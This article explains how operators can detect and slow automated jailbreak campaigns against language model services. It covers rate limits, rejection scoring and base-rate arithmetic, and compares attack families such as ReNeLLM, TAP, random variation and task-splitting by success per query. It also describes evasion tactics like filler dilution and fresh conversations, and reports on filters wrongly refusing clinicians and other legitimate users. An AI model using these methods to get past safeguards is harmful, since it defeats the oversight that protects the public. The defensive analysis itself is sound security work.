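# Defending a Language Model Service Against Automated Jailbreak Generation

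## What an automated campaign does and what the defender can see

A language model service gives people access to a large language model through a chat application or a programming interface (API) that other software calls. Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and many operators add filters that check what users send and what the model sends back. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to produce what these safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one request. Operators worry more about universal jailbreaks, which the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) defines as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests for a given model. The report comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems and whose staff have produced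 much of the public evidence on how well safeguards hold.

An automated jailbreak campaign uses a program to generate jailbreak attempts, read the replies and revise the next attempts. This takes less patience than writing jailbreaks by hand, but more queries. Every query passes through the operator's systems, so the operator can record it.

The threat here is a user who attacks the service directly. Rate limits and account bans do little against two other threats, attacks on open-weight models and prompt injection. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, can run it on private hardware where nobody counts queries, and can disable any monitoring model that came with it. In prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in a web page or document that the model reads for an innocent user, so the service would penalize the victim's account.

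### The campaign loop

The attacker's program generates a prompt, sends it to the target model, reads the reply, and uses it to revise the prompt. It repeats these steps until a reply passes the attacker's check or the budget runs out. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an example from the UK AI Security Institute. After a model declined a dangerous request, the institute's red team (staff who play the attacker) used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and the model eventually gave a detailed answer.

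A program can tolerate thousands of failures for one success far better than a person can. Each attempt uses one target call, meaning a query to the defended model, which costs money on a paid API. Many failed attempts also end in a rejection, meaning any refusal by the model or block by a filter that the service can log against an account. Others produce a vague or useless answer, which may leave no record beyond the call itself. If the operator closes the account, the attacker needs another one.

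The third step separates a campaign from blind guessing, and replies differ in how much they reveal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of that model's safety testing, outside testers received live feedback on the labels its safety classifiers assigned, along with the written reasoning of its monitoring model, neither of which real attackers get. OpenAI says this visibility made the testers' search for weak points much more systematic. For the same reason, an error message from the public service that names the filter and the rule helps the attacker's program.

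### Three families of campaign

A campaign built on fixed templates pairs each known jailbreak in a stored list with the harmful request. It costs almost nothing because it needs few calls to the target model and no second model. It also leaves the most recognizable trace, since the same wording appears repeatedly from unrelated accounts.

An attacker using repeated random variation alters or recombines known attacks and keeps whatever gets through. This takes little computing but hundreds or thousands of calls to the target. The operator sees high volume, many rejections and prompts that resemble one another.

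When another language model leads the search, it reads the target's replies and writes the next prompt. The attacker pays for two models, but each call to the target can achieve more, so the operator may have fewer rejections to count. Successive prompts may also share little wording, which leaves the operator less text to match. GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained to test its own systems, works this way. OpenAI can spend far more on such work than most attackers. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 combined several methods and used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip.

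Attackers can mix the three. For example, when a filter has learned to block a template, a program or a person can change the template so that it passes the defence, which produces an evolved prompt.

Low-effort methods are enough against a weakly defended system. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports a test of four leading models with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. The security non-profit ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Random assembly produced 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while expert guidance produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither approach produced any for Anthropic's Claude Fable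 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The three families of attack can produce different results against a strongly defended system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of all three on its new flagship model. Neither replaying known cyber jailbreaks nor systematically varying established attacks produced a qualifying exploit on the benchmark used. The automated search for new methods did find jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI then added mitigations for them. OpenAI's searches had a large advantage because they could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. Still, blocking known attacks and their variations does not show that a defence can withstand a search for new ones.

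### Four levels of observation

An operator can look for a campaign in a single prompt, a conversation, an account's history, or traffic across accounts, and different measures apply at each level. String matching blocks prompts that contain listed words or phrases or match listed regular expressions. Shape detection recognises an attack by its structure or statistics, regardless of its wording. An intent classifier is a model that classifies a prompt or exchange by what the sender is trying to obtain. Batch-level monitoring assesses many interactions together.

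| Level | What the operator can observe | Measures that work there | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt and its answer | Wording, structure, apparent aim | String matching, shape detection, intent classifiers | Earlier attempts by the same sender |
| One conversation | The direction of the exchange | Intent classifiers that read the whole exchange | Attempts restarted in a fresh conversation |
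| One account | Number and pace of calls, rejections | Rate limits, query budgets, rejection tracking, suspension | A campaign split over several accounts |
| Traffic across accounts | Similar prompts and shared patterns of use | Batch-level monitoring | Campaigns too small or too varied to group |

When judging a single prompt, a defender can catch more by checking the model's answer as well. In OpenAI's test on a deliberately difficult set, its GPT-5.6 monitors caught 87.7% of high-risk biology material by checking prompts, 89.7% by checking the model's output, and 94.8% overall. The cybersecurity figures were lower, at 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. Even good classifiers therefore miss some hard cases, and a program that can try a thousand times will find some of them.

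A whole conversation can reveal a harmful aim that no single message shows. OpenAI tests Astra on exchanges about violence and self-harm where this is typically the case. An automated campaign can easily avoid conversation-level detection by opening a new conversation for every attempt.

An automated campaign cannot easily change the account it uses. When an account crosses set risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes for human review, and can then restrict, suspend or ban it. Repeated attempts count as a signal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a milder step for accounts the company rates as higher risk, in which the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitors take in more context. A business that builds on the API may serve thousands of people through a single account, so OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for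 each end user. It can then act against the attacker without affecting the others.

The widest level exists because attackers can divide their work. In its threat model for Astra, OpenAI describes a user who combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful whole. An operator can link those steps only if it has data that connects them. For example, OpenAI's separate system for monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour cannot join API requests into one sequence when they carry no persistent conversation identifier. Misuse monitoring has the same constraint, and later analysis cannot recover data that the operator did not log at the time.

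### Success rates, false alarms and base rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of tries. The rate means little without that number, because success rises with the number of calls to the target model. OpenAI accounts for this in its test with multi-turn attackers. If an attacker gets *n* attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*.

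The choice of attacks matters as much. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the per-prompt success rates were 8.5% and 41%. But attacker models had written those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, which biased the test against the older model. Results on a fixed set are also weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an adaptive attack, which somebody designs or tunes to defeat that defence.

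A defence also has a false positive rate, the share of legitimate prompts or users that it wrongly flags. Catching more attacks usually raises this rate. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's models on a set of biology requests, some of which it had marked for refusal. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the marked requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 4.7% of the benign ones, compared with 1% for Sol.

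A false positive rate of even half a percent sounds harmless until one multiplies it by the traffic. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.5%. A million prompts then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 legitimate prompts. The filter flags 95 of the attacks and about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts, so under 2% of its alarms are real. In general, with *p* for the base rate (the share of prompts that are attacks), *r* for the share of attacks caught and *f* for the false positive rate:

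share of alarms that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A better catch rate hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. A filter that caught all 100 attacks would still produce about 5,000 false alarms, so that share would stay just under 2%. Only a lower false positive rate or a higher base rate would raise it much. For half the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

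The base rate in this example is an assumption, but a plausible one. Before release, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. That figure is for bad outputs, not attacks, but it gives an idea of how rare a filter's targets are.

One way to raise the base rate is to check in stages. OpenAI scans conversations for sensitive topics with a fast classifier and passes only the flagged material to a slower model that reasons about the content. If the alarms from the example go through a second check with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's, about 90 attacks and 25 legitimate prompts remain, so 78% of the remaining alarms are real. That independence is doubtful, because the next classifier will often flag the same legitimate prompts that one classifier wrongly flags.

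The defender can also count flags by account. If all 100 attacks come from one account, that account collects about 95 flags, while a legitimate account that sends 100 prompts collects half a flag on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, since a toxicologist or a security engineer may trip the same filter every working day. Even so, repeated flags can be useful evidence about an account when the filter is too noisy for a single flag to justify a ban.

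### How much effort it takes to break leading safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the effort required has increased. The institute compared attacks on two leading models released six months apart, both targeting biological misuse, one of the best defended domains. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took over 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak, roughly 40 times the effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

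Protection varies widely, and that result describes the strong end. Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across providers, the time to break recent models ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls time-to-break a pretty rough metric and attributes the gains mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, because more capable models were only slightly more robust. An operator therefore cannot rely on a model upgrade in place of that investment, or assume that protection measured in one domain extends to another.

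Universal jailbreaks still took hours to develop in 2026. In May, The Decoder reported that the institute had needed six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. For GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected more testing to find similar ones.

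This seems to clash with FAR.AI's result. Its search for universal jailbreaks cost more than $14,200 on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none, while universal jailbreaks cost roughly $58 each on Grok 4.5 and $278 each on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But FAR.AI and the institute used different attackers. FAR.AI combined public techniques and describes its standard as a minimum, while the institute used experts who could read the exact policy wording and see how the classifiers responded. A campaign assembled from public material will probably get results closer to FAR.AI's, and a skilled and patient one will get results between FAR.AI's and the institute's.

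Hours of expert time also measure only how hard a jailbreak is to find. *Explained* (Kumari, 2026) summarises a severity framework in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scores ease of discovery separately from ease of deployment. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take a few minutes to reuse, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it as a fixed template.

OpenAI lists no jailbreak test by the institute among its safeguard evaluations for Astra, so the institute's most recent published results on a leading OpenAI model's jailbreak safeguards are for GPT-5.6. Four private red-teaming organisations tested Astra and received feedback on which safeguards had blocked them. OpenAI reports that none found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria.

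## Setting rate limits and query budgets

The experts who took hours to break leading models could query them the whole time. An operator can allow ordinary users far fewer queries. A rate limit caps what a user may send in a short period, usually a minute, and a query budget caps the total over a longer one, such as a day. Most services already have rate limits to keep a surge of requests from slowing the service for everyone. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a guide for its API customers, lists this as one of their purposes. These limits hinder a jailbreak campaign more when the attack needs more tries, and in the best comparison so far that number varied more than tenfold.

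### Three ways to enforce a limit

A fixed window keeps one counter per user and resets it at set times, such as the start of every minute. This takes little memory and computation, but it allows bursts above the limit around each reset. With a limit of 60 prompts a minute, a program can send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next.

A sliding window closes that gap by counting the requests from the past 60 seconds whenever a new one arrives. This requires storing the time of each recent request. An approximation that uses less memory stores only the counts for the current and previous minutes. For example, 15 seconds into a minute, it adds three quarters of the previous minute's count to the current one.

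A token bucket gives each user a store of tokens that has a maximum size and refills at a steady rate. Each request uses one token, and the system refuses a request if less than one token is left. (These tokens are units of allowance. Providers also use the word for the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) When a request arrives, the system works out:

tokens available = the smaller of (capacity) and (tokens left after the last request + refill rate × time since then)

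If a bucket holds 10 tokens and gains one every 6 seconds, a user who has been idle can send 10 prompts at once. An eleventh prompt sent three seconds later fails because the bucket holds only half a token, but it would pass at six seconds. After a minute without prompts, the bucket is full again.

A person typing would rarely notice a limit of 10 prompts a minute, but a program that runs all day can send an initial 10 prompts plus another 14,400. To slow a campaign, the operator needs a second bucket that refills much more slowly. One with a capacity of 100 and a new token every 86.4 seconds allows 1,000 prompts a day (1,100 on the first). A person can still send 100 prompts in a busy hour, while a program uses up the 100 within minutes and then has to wait almost a minute and a half for each new prompt.

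Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a token bucket for the company's API and warns that the API might enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second, so that short bursts trigger errors even when the minute's total is low. Per-second enforcement smooths server load but does almost nothing to stop a jailbreak program that spaces out its requests.

### What to count and whom to charge

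An operator can count requests, text tokens or money. OpenAI counts requests and tokens, each per minute and per day, and applies whichever limit the customer reaches first. In OpenAI's own example, 20 requests of 100 tokens each exhaust a limit of 20 requests per minute, even though they use only 2,000 tokens of a 150,000-token limit. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* lists separate limits for requests, input tokens and output tokens.

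Request limits suit automated jailbreaking best. Jailbreak attempts and refusals are often short, so a campaign can make many attempts while using few tokens. Token limits mostly restrict people who send long documents, but they are still worth having against attacks that fill the prompt with text.

Spending limits are a weaker defence. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* describes hard spending limits for an organisation or a project, which protect a customer against an unexpected bill. According to the same page, OpenAI moves customers to higher usage tiers as they spend more, which usually raises their rate limits. An attacker with a budget can therefore make more attempts.

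The operator must also decide whose allowance each request counts against. OpenAI sets its limits for organisations and projects, and Anthropic for organisations, so a customer cannot gain capacity by creating more API keys. But if the customer runs a public chatbot, one abusive visitor can use up the allowance that all visitors share, so the customer also needs to set a limit for each visitor.

A service without accounts can set rate limits by network address, but a university may send all its traffic through a few addresses, so one student's script could lock out the whole campus. Setting limits by account is usually better, although an attacker can open several accounts.

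Whatever key the limit uses, it should cover every route to the same safeguards. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic pools its limits on Amazon's cloud service by model family, so switching between versions of Claude Opus brings no new allowance. Batch processing, in which customers queue work for later, often has a separate limit. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation shows 4,000 requests per minute for a group of models and room for 500,000 requests in the batch queue. A query budget meant to stop campaigns has to count both regular and batch requests.

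### How success grows with the number of tries

Suppose that each try has the same chance *s* of success, independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in *N* tries is then

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 tries, 63% within 100 and 99.3% within 500. Under this assumption, cutting the query budget from 100 tries to 10 removes most of the risk.

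In real attacks, success rises more slowly with repeated tries than this curve predicts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how often random variation of a prompt succeeds in up to 10,000 tries, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. The researchers checked by hand every reply that their automated judge had flagged. The models are now old, but the way success grew with more tries is still relevant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 41% of the requests within 100 tries, 68% within 500 and 78% within 10,000. If every request had the same chance per try, 41% at 100 tries would imply 93% at 500 and 99.5% at 1,000.

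This happens because some requests are easier to jailbreak than others. The easy ones succeed early, so later tries go to requests that the model refuses more consistently. Hughes and colleagues found that mostly the same requests were hard for different models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

A generous limit therefore achieves little. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cutting the allowance from 10,000 tries to 500 would have lowered the attacker's success rate by 10 percentage points, and cutting it further to 100 would have lowered it by another 27. The effect also depends on the model, since 53% to 71% of all successes on Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 tries, compared with 22% to 30% on Gemini models. A spending cap would have had to be very low to matter, because 100 tries on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

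#### Predicting large numbers of tries from small ones

An operator may want to know what 1,000 tries would achieve without paying for 1,000 tries on every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method called SABER. It assumes that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still hold out then shrinks as a power of the number of tries:

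share holding out after *N* tries ≈ share holding out after *n* tries × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

The exponent α comes from the pattern of successes in the small test. Take α = 0.4, a value that the paper uses in a simulation, and suppose half the requests hold out after 100 tries. About 20% would hold out after 1,000, whereas a single common chance would leave 0.1%. A larger α means that success grows faster. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, against its own formula.)

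Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious alternative, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it assumes that a request that never succeeded in 100 tries never will.

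Two later papers dispute the curve, in opposite directions. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) is the more reassuring one. In its tests, some requests succeeded on nearly every try, and a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. A single Beta distribution could not represent this pattern, so the paper's fit had to include a group of requests with no chance of success, however many times they are tried.

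Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that the exponent relating attack success to the number of tries changes as tries increase. In the runs with up to 10,000 tries, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at hundreds of tries, so a forecast based on a few tries would underestimate success over many. The experiments used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unclear how far the result applies to large commercial models.

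Neither dispute matters much to an operator that knows its own limit. If an account gets 1,000 calls a day, the red team can use 1,000 calls on a sample of requests and measure the result directly. SABER is most useful for deciding whether that test is worth the money.

### Eleven attacks on the same budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared random variation with ten other attacks, with every attack limited to 100 calls to the target model per harmful request. The comparison used 200 HarmBench requests and five models: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. Three of the ten other attacks used fixed templates, and the other seven, including TAP and ReNeLLM, used a second language model to direct the search.

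Operators could adopt the counting rule. Each response from the target model counts as one call, even if it is a refusal, a blocked reply, or one of several responses to the same request. A run stops at the first success. If an attack fails on a request, that request counts as 100 calls in the average.

The last column below applies the averages to an account with 1,000 calls a day.

| Attack | Average success | Average calls per request | Harmful requests attempted with 1,000 calls |
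|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 | 256 |
| Random variation | 81.3% | 42.5 | 24 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 | 25 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 65.9% | 48.8 | 20 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 61.7% | 51.2 | 20 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 | 21 |
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 | 16 |
| AutoDAN | 27.7% | 80.4 | 12 |
| Fixed templates, strongest set of 8 | 90.7% | at most 8 | at least 125 |
| Fixed templates, set of 5 | 88.5% | at most 5 | at least 200 |
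| Fixed templates, weakest set of 8 | 24.1% | at most 8 | at least 125 |

Which attack looks strongest depends on the allowance. On the smaller Llama model, TAP led random variation by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 calls, but after 100 calls random variation was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. The same thing happened in the average over all five models when He and colleagues repeated the comparison on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests:

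| Calls allowed per request | Random variation | TAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 16.4% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 27.2% | 36.4% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 38.4% | 45.2% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 71.6% | 99.4% |

The absolute success rates may be unreliable because a single automated judge, Meta's Llama Guard 4, scored all of these results. When a run stops at the first reply the judge accepts, each extra try is another chance for the judge to be wrong. A judge that wrongly accepted 0.5% of harmless replies, independently each time, would report success on 39% of requests within 100 tries even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Such errors inflate the measured success rates of attacks that use many calls more than those of attacks that use few. Judges can be much worse than this. In a human audit of two other judges, Biroli found that only 14% of the replies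 flagged by one were harmful, compared with 79% for the other.

The paper also doesn't describe a separate filter in front of the five models, so the results reflect the models' own training to refuse. A commercial service that runs classifiers on its prompts and answers should block more jailbreaks.

### What a daily limit slows and what it barely touches

With 1,000 calls a day, an attacker using random variation can attempt about 24 harmful requests and succeed on about 19. An attacker using ReNeLLM can attempt about 256 and succeed on about 253. To hold the second attacker to 24 harmful requests a day, the operator would have to cut the limit to about 94 calls, which many ordinary users would exceed.

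A rate limit therefore slows random variation and most of the searches led by a language model, but it has little effect on ReNeLLM or a good set of fixed templates. ReNeLLM makes fewer calls to the target by making more calls to the attacker's own model, which the operator's limit doesn't cover. On the smaller Llama model, it needed one target call and about 17 calls to the attacker's model to reach 60% success on JailbreakBench, while PAIR needed 13 target calls and about 7 to the attacker's model. The attacker's model had only 7 billion parameters, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can easily run the extra calls.

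Limits seem to be more useful when the model is better defended, because every refusal that the attacker has to work around uses up more of the allowance. He et al. also ran three of the attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 20 calls per request and GPT-4o as a stricter judge. Random variation succeeded on 7% of requests, and TAP and ReNeLLM on 35% each. ReNeLLM no longer succeeded mostly within the first few calls; its success rate was 14.7% after 5 calls and 21% after 10. Interpolating between the published points gives an average of about 16 calls per request. At that rate, 1,000 calls cover about 62 requests and yield about 22 successes, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. The change of judge accounts for an unknown part of the drop.

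These figures all describe an attacker with a long list of requests. Someone who wants one particular answer can use the whole day's allowance of 1,000 calls on it, ten times as many as the attacks had in the main test. Daily limits work best against harms that need volume, such as producing thousands of scam messages. An operator shouldn't expect them to help much with biological weapons, where a single good answer may do all the harm.

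### What limits cost heavy users

Plenty of legitimate software sends more requests than a jailbreak campaign does. A company may sort 20,000 customer emails overnight, and a coding agent may make a request after every step. The sample limit of 4,000 requests per minute in Anthropic's documentation would allow 5.76 million a day. A customer with that limit could use up a budget of 1,000 calls in 15 seconds.

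A single daily query budget won't suit every account. Suppose an operator has 200,000 accounts and sets the budget at a level that 99.9% of them stay under each day. That limit will still cut off 200 accounts a day, and these are likely to include some of the operator's best customers.

Operators commonly start with low limits and raise them over time. Anthropic describes its starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse, and raises them automatically as an organisation builds up a history of use. This puts the tightest limits on new accounts, where the operator knows least about the user. But a customer with a long payment history may still be an attacker, and anyone who steals an old account gets its higher limits. If limits rose with volume alone, an attacker could raise them by continuing the campaign, so the operator should also look at how many of the account's requests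 were rejected.

### Logs that show a badly set limit

When a user exceeds a limit, the API usually returns error 429, the standard web code for too many requests. In Anthropic's API, the error message identifies the limit and the response gives the number of seconds to wait. Attackers can use this information to pace their requests, but so can any well-written customer program, which would otherwise keep retrying and add to the load. Hiding the information would hurt customers more than attackers, who can find the limit by counting how many requests succeed before the error.

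The responses already carry most of what the operator needs to log. AWS's *Rate limits* lists headers for the size of each limit, the amount remaining and the time of the next reset, with separate values for requests and for tokens. Stored for each account next to its rejections, these values point to different faults:

| Pattern in the logs | Likely fault | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Established accounts get 429 errors in bursts but use little of their daily budget | The bucket is too small | Raise the capacity and keep the refill rate |
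| Established accounts with few rejections run out every day | The daily budget is too low for them | Move them to a higher tier |
| Many accounts at one address fail at the same moment | The limit uses the address as its key | Charge the accounts instead |
| New accounts make hundreds of calls, mostly rejected, and never see a 429 | The limit is too loose | Lower the starting tier |

Operators can easily miss a limit that is too loose, because it produces no errors or complaints. They can check a proposed limit by replaying the logs of past campaigns against it, including the red team's own, and counting how many calls each would have made before its first success. If most campaigns would have succeeded before the limit stopped them, the limit protects the servers but does little to prevent jailbreaks.

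## Tracking each user's rejections

A rate limit counts all calls equally, so the operator has to set it high enough for busy honest customers. Rejections distinguish attackers from honest users better. Most people rarely get one, while a program searching for a jailbreak gets dozens because most of its attempts fail. An operator that counts rejections by account can often act on a campaign well before it reaches the rate limit. How well this works depends on how often honest users get rejected and whether the attacker tries to keep the count low.

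### What to count

A service that filters both prompts and answers can log three kinds of rejection. It logs an input flag when a filter stops a prompt before it reaches the model, a model refusal when the model receives the prompt but declines to answer, and an output block when a second filter stops an answer the model has begun to generate.

Output blocks deserve the most attention, because the prompt had already got past the input filter and the model's training, and only the last layer stopped it. Refusals are the hardest to count because they arrive as ordinary text, and "I can't help with that" may refer to a missing attachment. The operator needs either a classifier that detects safety refusals in the replies or a model that returns a code whenever it refuses on safety grounds. A request that triggers more than one layer should count once, under its most serious event, so that a single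 attempt doesn't look like several.

### How many honest users a threshold flags

Suppose the safeguards reject 0.5% of an honest user's requests, an average of one in every 200. If rejections are independent, an honest user will have six or more in 200 requests about 0.06% of the time, so a threshold of six would wrongly flag roughly 600 of every million honest users. An account that has half its requests rejected would average 100 rejections over the same 200 requests, and would usually reach six within the first 15.

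As with single prompts, the low base rate reduces the share of flags that are correct. If those million accounts include 100 attackers, only about 14% of the flagged accounts will belong to attackers, even with a threshold that catches all 100.

The true number of false flags is probably much higher, because honest rejections aren't independent. Someone whose prompt gets blocked by mistake usually rewords it and tries again, and the same topic sets off the same filter. Suppose that honest rejections always come in threes, while the overall rate stays at 0.5%. The user now averages a third of a burst per 200 requests, and two bursts are enough to reach the threshold:

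chance of two or more bursts = 1 − e^(−1/3) × (1 + 1/3) ≈ 4.5%

That is 45,000 false flags per million users instead of 600, with no change in how often the filters make mistakes.

If the operator counts every burst of similar prompts as one incident, a whole campaign of random variation will also count as one. The length of the burst is the best way to tell such a campaign from a person retrying, since most people give up after a few tries, while random variation averaged about 42 calls per harmful request in the comparison of eleven attacks. One workable rule is to count the first five similar rejections as a single incident and each later one separately.

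Honest users also differ in how often their requests are rejected. A toxicologist with a 5% rejection rate averages ten rejections in 200 requests, so a threshold of six flags more than 90% of such users. If 1% of users are like this, they add over 9,000 false flags per million users, about 15 times as many as everyone else produces when rejections are independent.

Security researchers, clinicians and novelists are likely to be in this group, because they write about exploits, overdoses and murders for work. In a thread about psychiatric notes on Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), a moderator acknowledged that routine clinical phrases such as "suicidal thoughts denied" can trigger the self-harm filter. A clinic that processes its notes this way would get rejections every working day.

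Verification helps some of these people. OpenAI runs a special access program for life-science research. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of its help articles, lists a Cyber Verification Program and exceptions to the usage policy. Novelists are harder to accommodate because they usually have no employer or licence to show.

### Weights and decay

A plain count treats a mild refusal last month like an output block this morning. A score can take both seriousness and age into account. Microsoft, for example, considers the frequency and severity of harmful content when it looks for patterns of abuse. A simple version updates the score at each rejection:

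new score = old score × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + *w*

Here *t* is the time since the last rejection, *h* is the half-life (the time a score takes to fall by half), and *w* is the weight of the new event. An operator might give a refusal or an input flag a weight of 1 and an output block a weight of 3.

In principle, an event's weight should reflect how much more common it is among attackers' requests than among honest users'. If attackers have half their requests rejected and honest users 0.5%, an attacker's request is 100 times as likely to be rejected. Statisticians would add the logarithm of that ratio, 4.6, to the account's score for each rejection. They would also subtract 0.69 for each request that passes, because attackers' requests pass about half as often. An attacker could then cancel each rejection with seven harmless requests, so it's safer to let the score fall only with time.

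With a half-life of seven days, an account that collects 100 refusals in an hour needs about 23 days to get back down to a score of 10. The half-life and the threshold together also fix how many rejections an account can keep up indefinitely:

sustainable rejections per day ≈ 0.69 × threshold ÷ half-life in days

A threshold of 20 with a seven-day half-life allows about two rejections a day. An honest user who sends 40 prompts a day and has 0.5% of them rejected would have a score of around 2.

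A shorter half-life lets an attacker wait out the penalty, and a longer one punishes honest users for old mistakes. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes a policy with a similar effect. The company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly violate its rules, and remove the filters after a period with few or no violations.

### Dilution by harmless queries

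If the threshold is a share of requests, an attacker can stay under it by adding harmless requests. Suppose a typical honest user has 0.5% of requests rejected by mistake, while 1% of an attacker's requests are attacks and half of those are rejected. If the harmless requests never trigger a filter, the attacker's expected rejection rate is also 0.5%, or one in 200 requests. If they trigger false alarms at the usual rate, the attacker's rejection rate is about twice the normal one. The difference would be noticeable over 10,000 requests, with about 100 rejections instead of 50, but many honest professionals would have similar rejection rates.

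However, filler counts against the query budget, so a budget that barely limits ReNeLLM on its own becomes a serious obstacle when the attacker must also keep the rejection rate down. With 1,000 calls a day, an attacker who keeps attacks to 1% of traffic can make ten attack calls. ReNeLLM averaged 3.9 calls per harmful request, so it could attempt two or three requests a day instead of 256. Random variation would need more than four days for one request.

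Filler doesn't lower the decaying score at all. An account allowed two rejections a day, with half its attacks rejected, gets about four attack calls a day no matter how much else it sends. The operator can't apply that threshold to a business that sends 20,000 requests a day, because 100 of its legitimate requests would be rejected daily. Such a customer needs a threshold based on the share of its requests that are rejected, so dilution works best from inside a large account.

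None of this helps against misuse that is rarely rejected. In January 2025, a man detonated an explosive device in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Press reports said he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Such a question would not normally add to a rejection count.

### Judging the prompts that passed

The operator can score every prompt for suspicion and judge the user's record as a whole, instead of counting rejections. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they call a stateful defence, in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They focused on attackers who split a harmful task into separate questions that each look harmless.

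The researchers first needed questions that would give such an attacker a reason to use a well-guarded model. Their method, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, started from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and used GPT-4.1 to generate 4,800 more harmful versions of its questions. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, using agreement as a stand-in for correctness. From those, they kept the 1,227 that Claude Sonnet refused, and then the 50 biology questions that two weaker models mostly got wrong. They also added some questions on cybersecurity.

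Splitting the task helped most against the strictest models. With 12 calls allowed per biology question, GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly, 18.7% with the best of four jailbreaks, and 50.6% with splitting. On the more permissive Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting (88.7% versus 82%). The gains on cybersecurity questions were smaller. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the methods.

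A rejection counter can still help here. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the partial questions, so an attacker who sent nothing else would have about half of their requests rejected, like the blatant account in the earlier example. An attacker who also sends filler requests is harder to detect.

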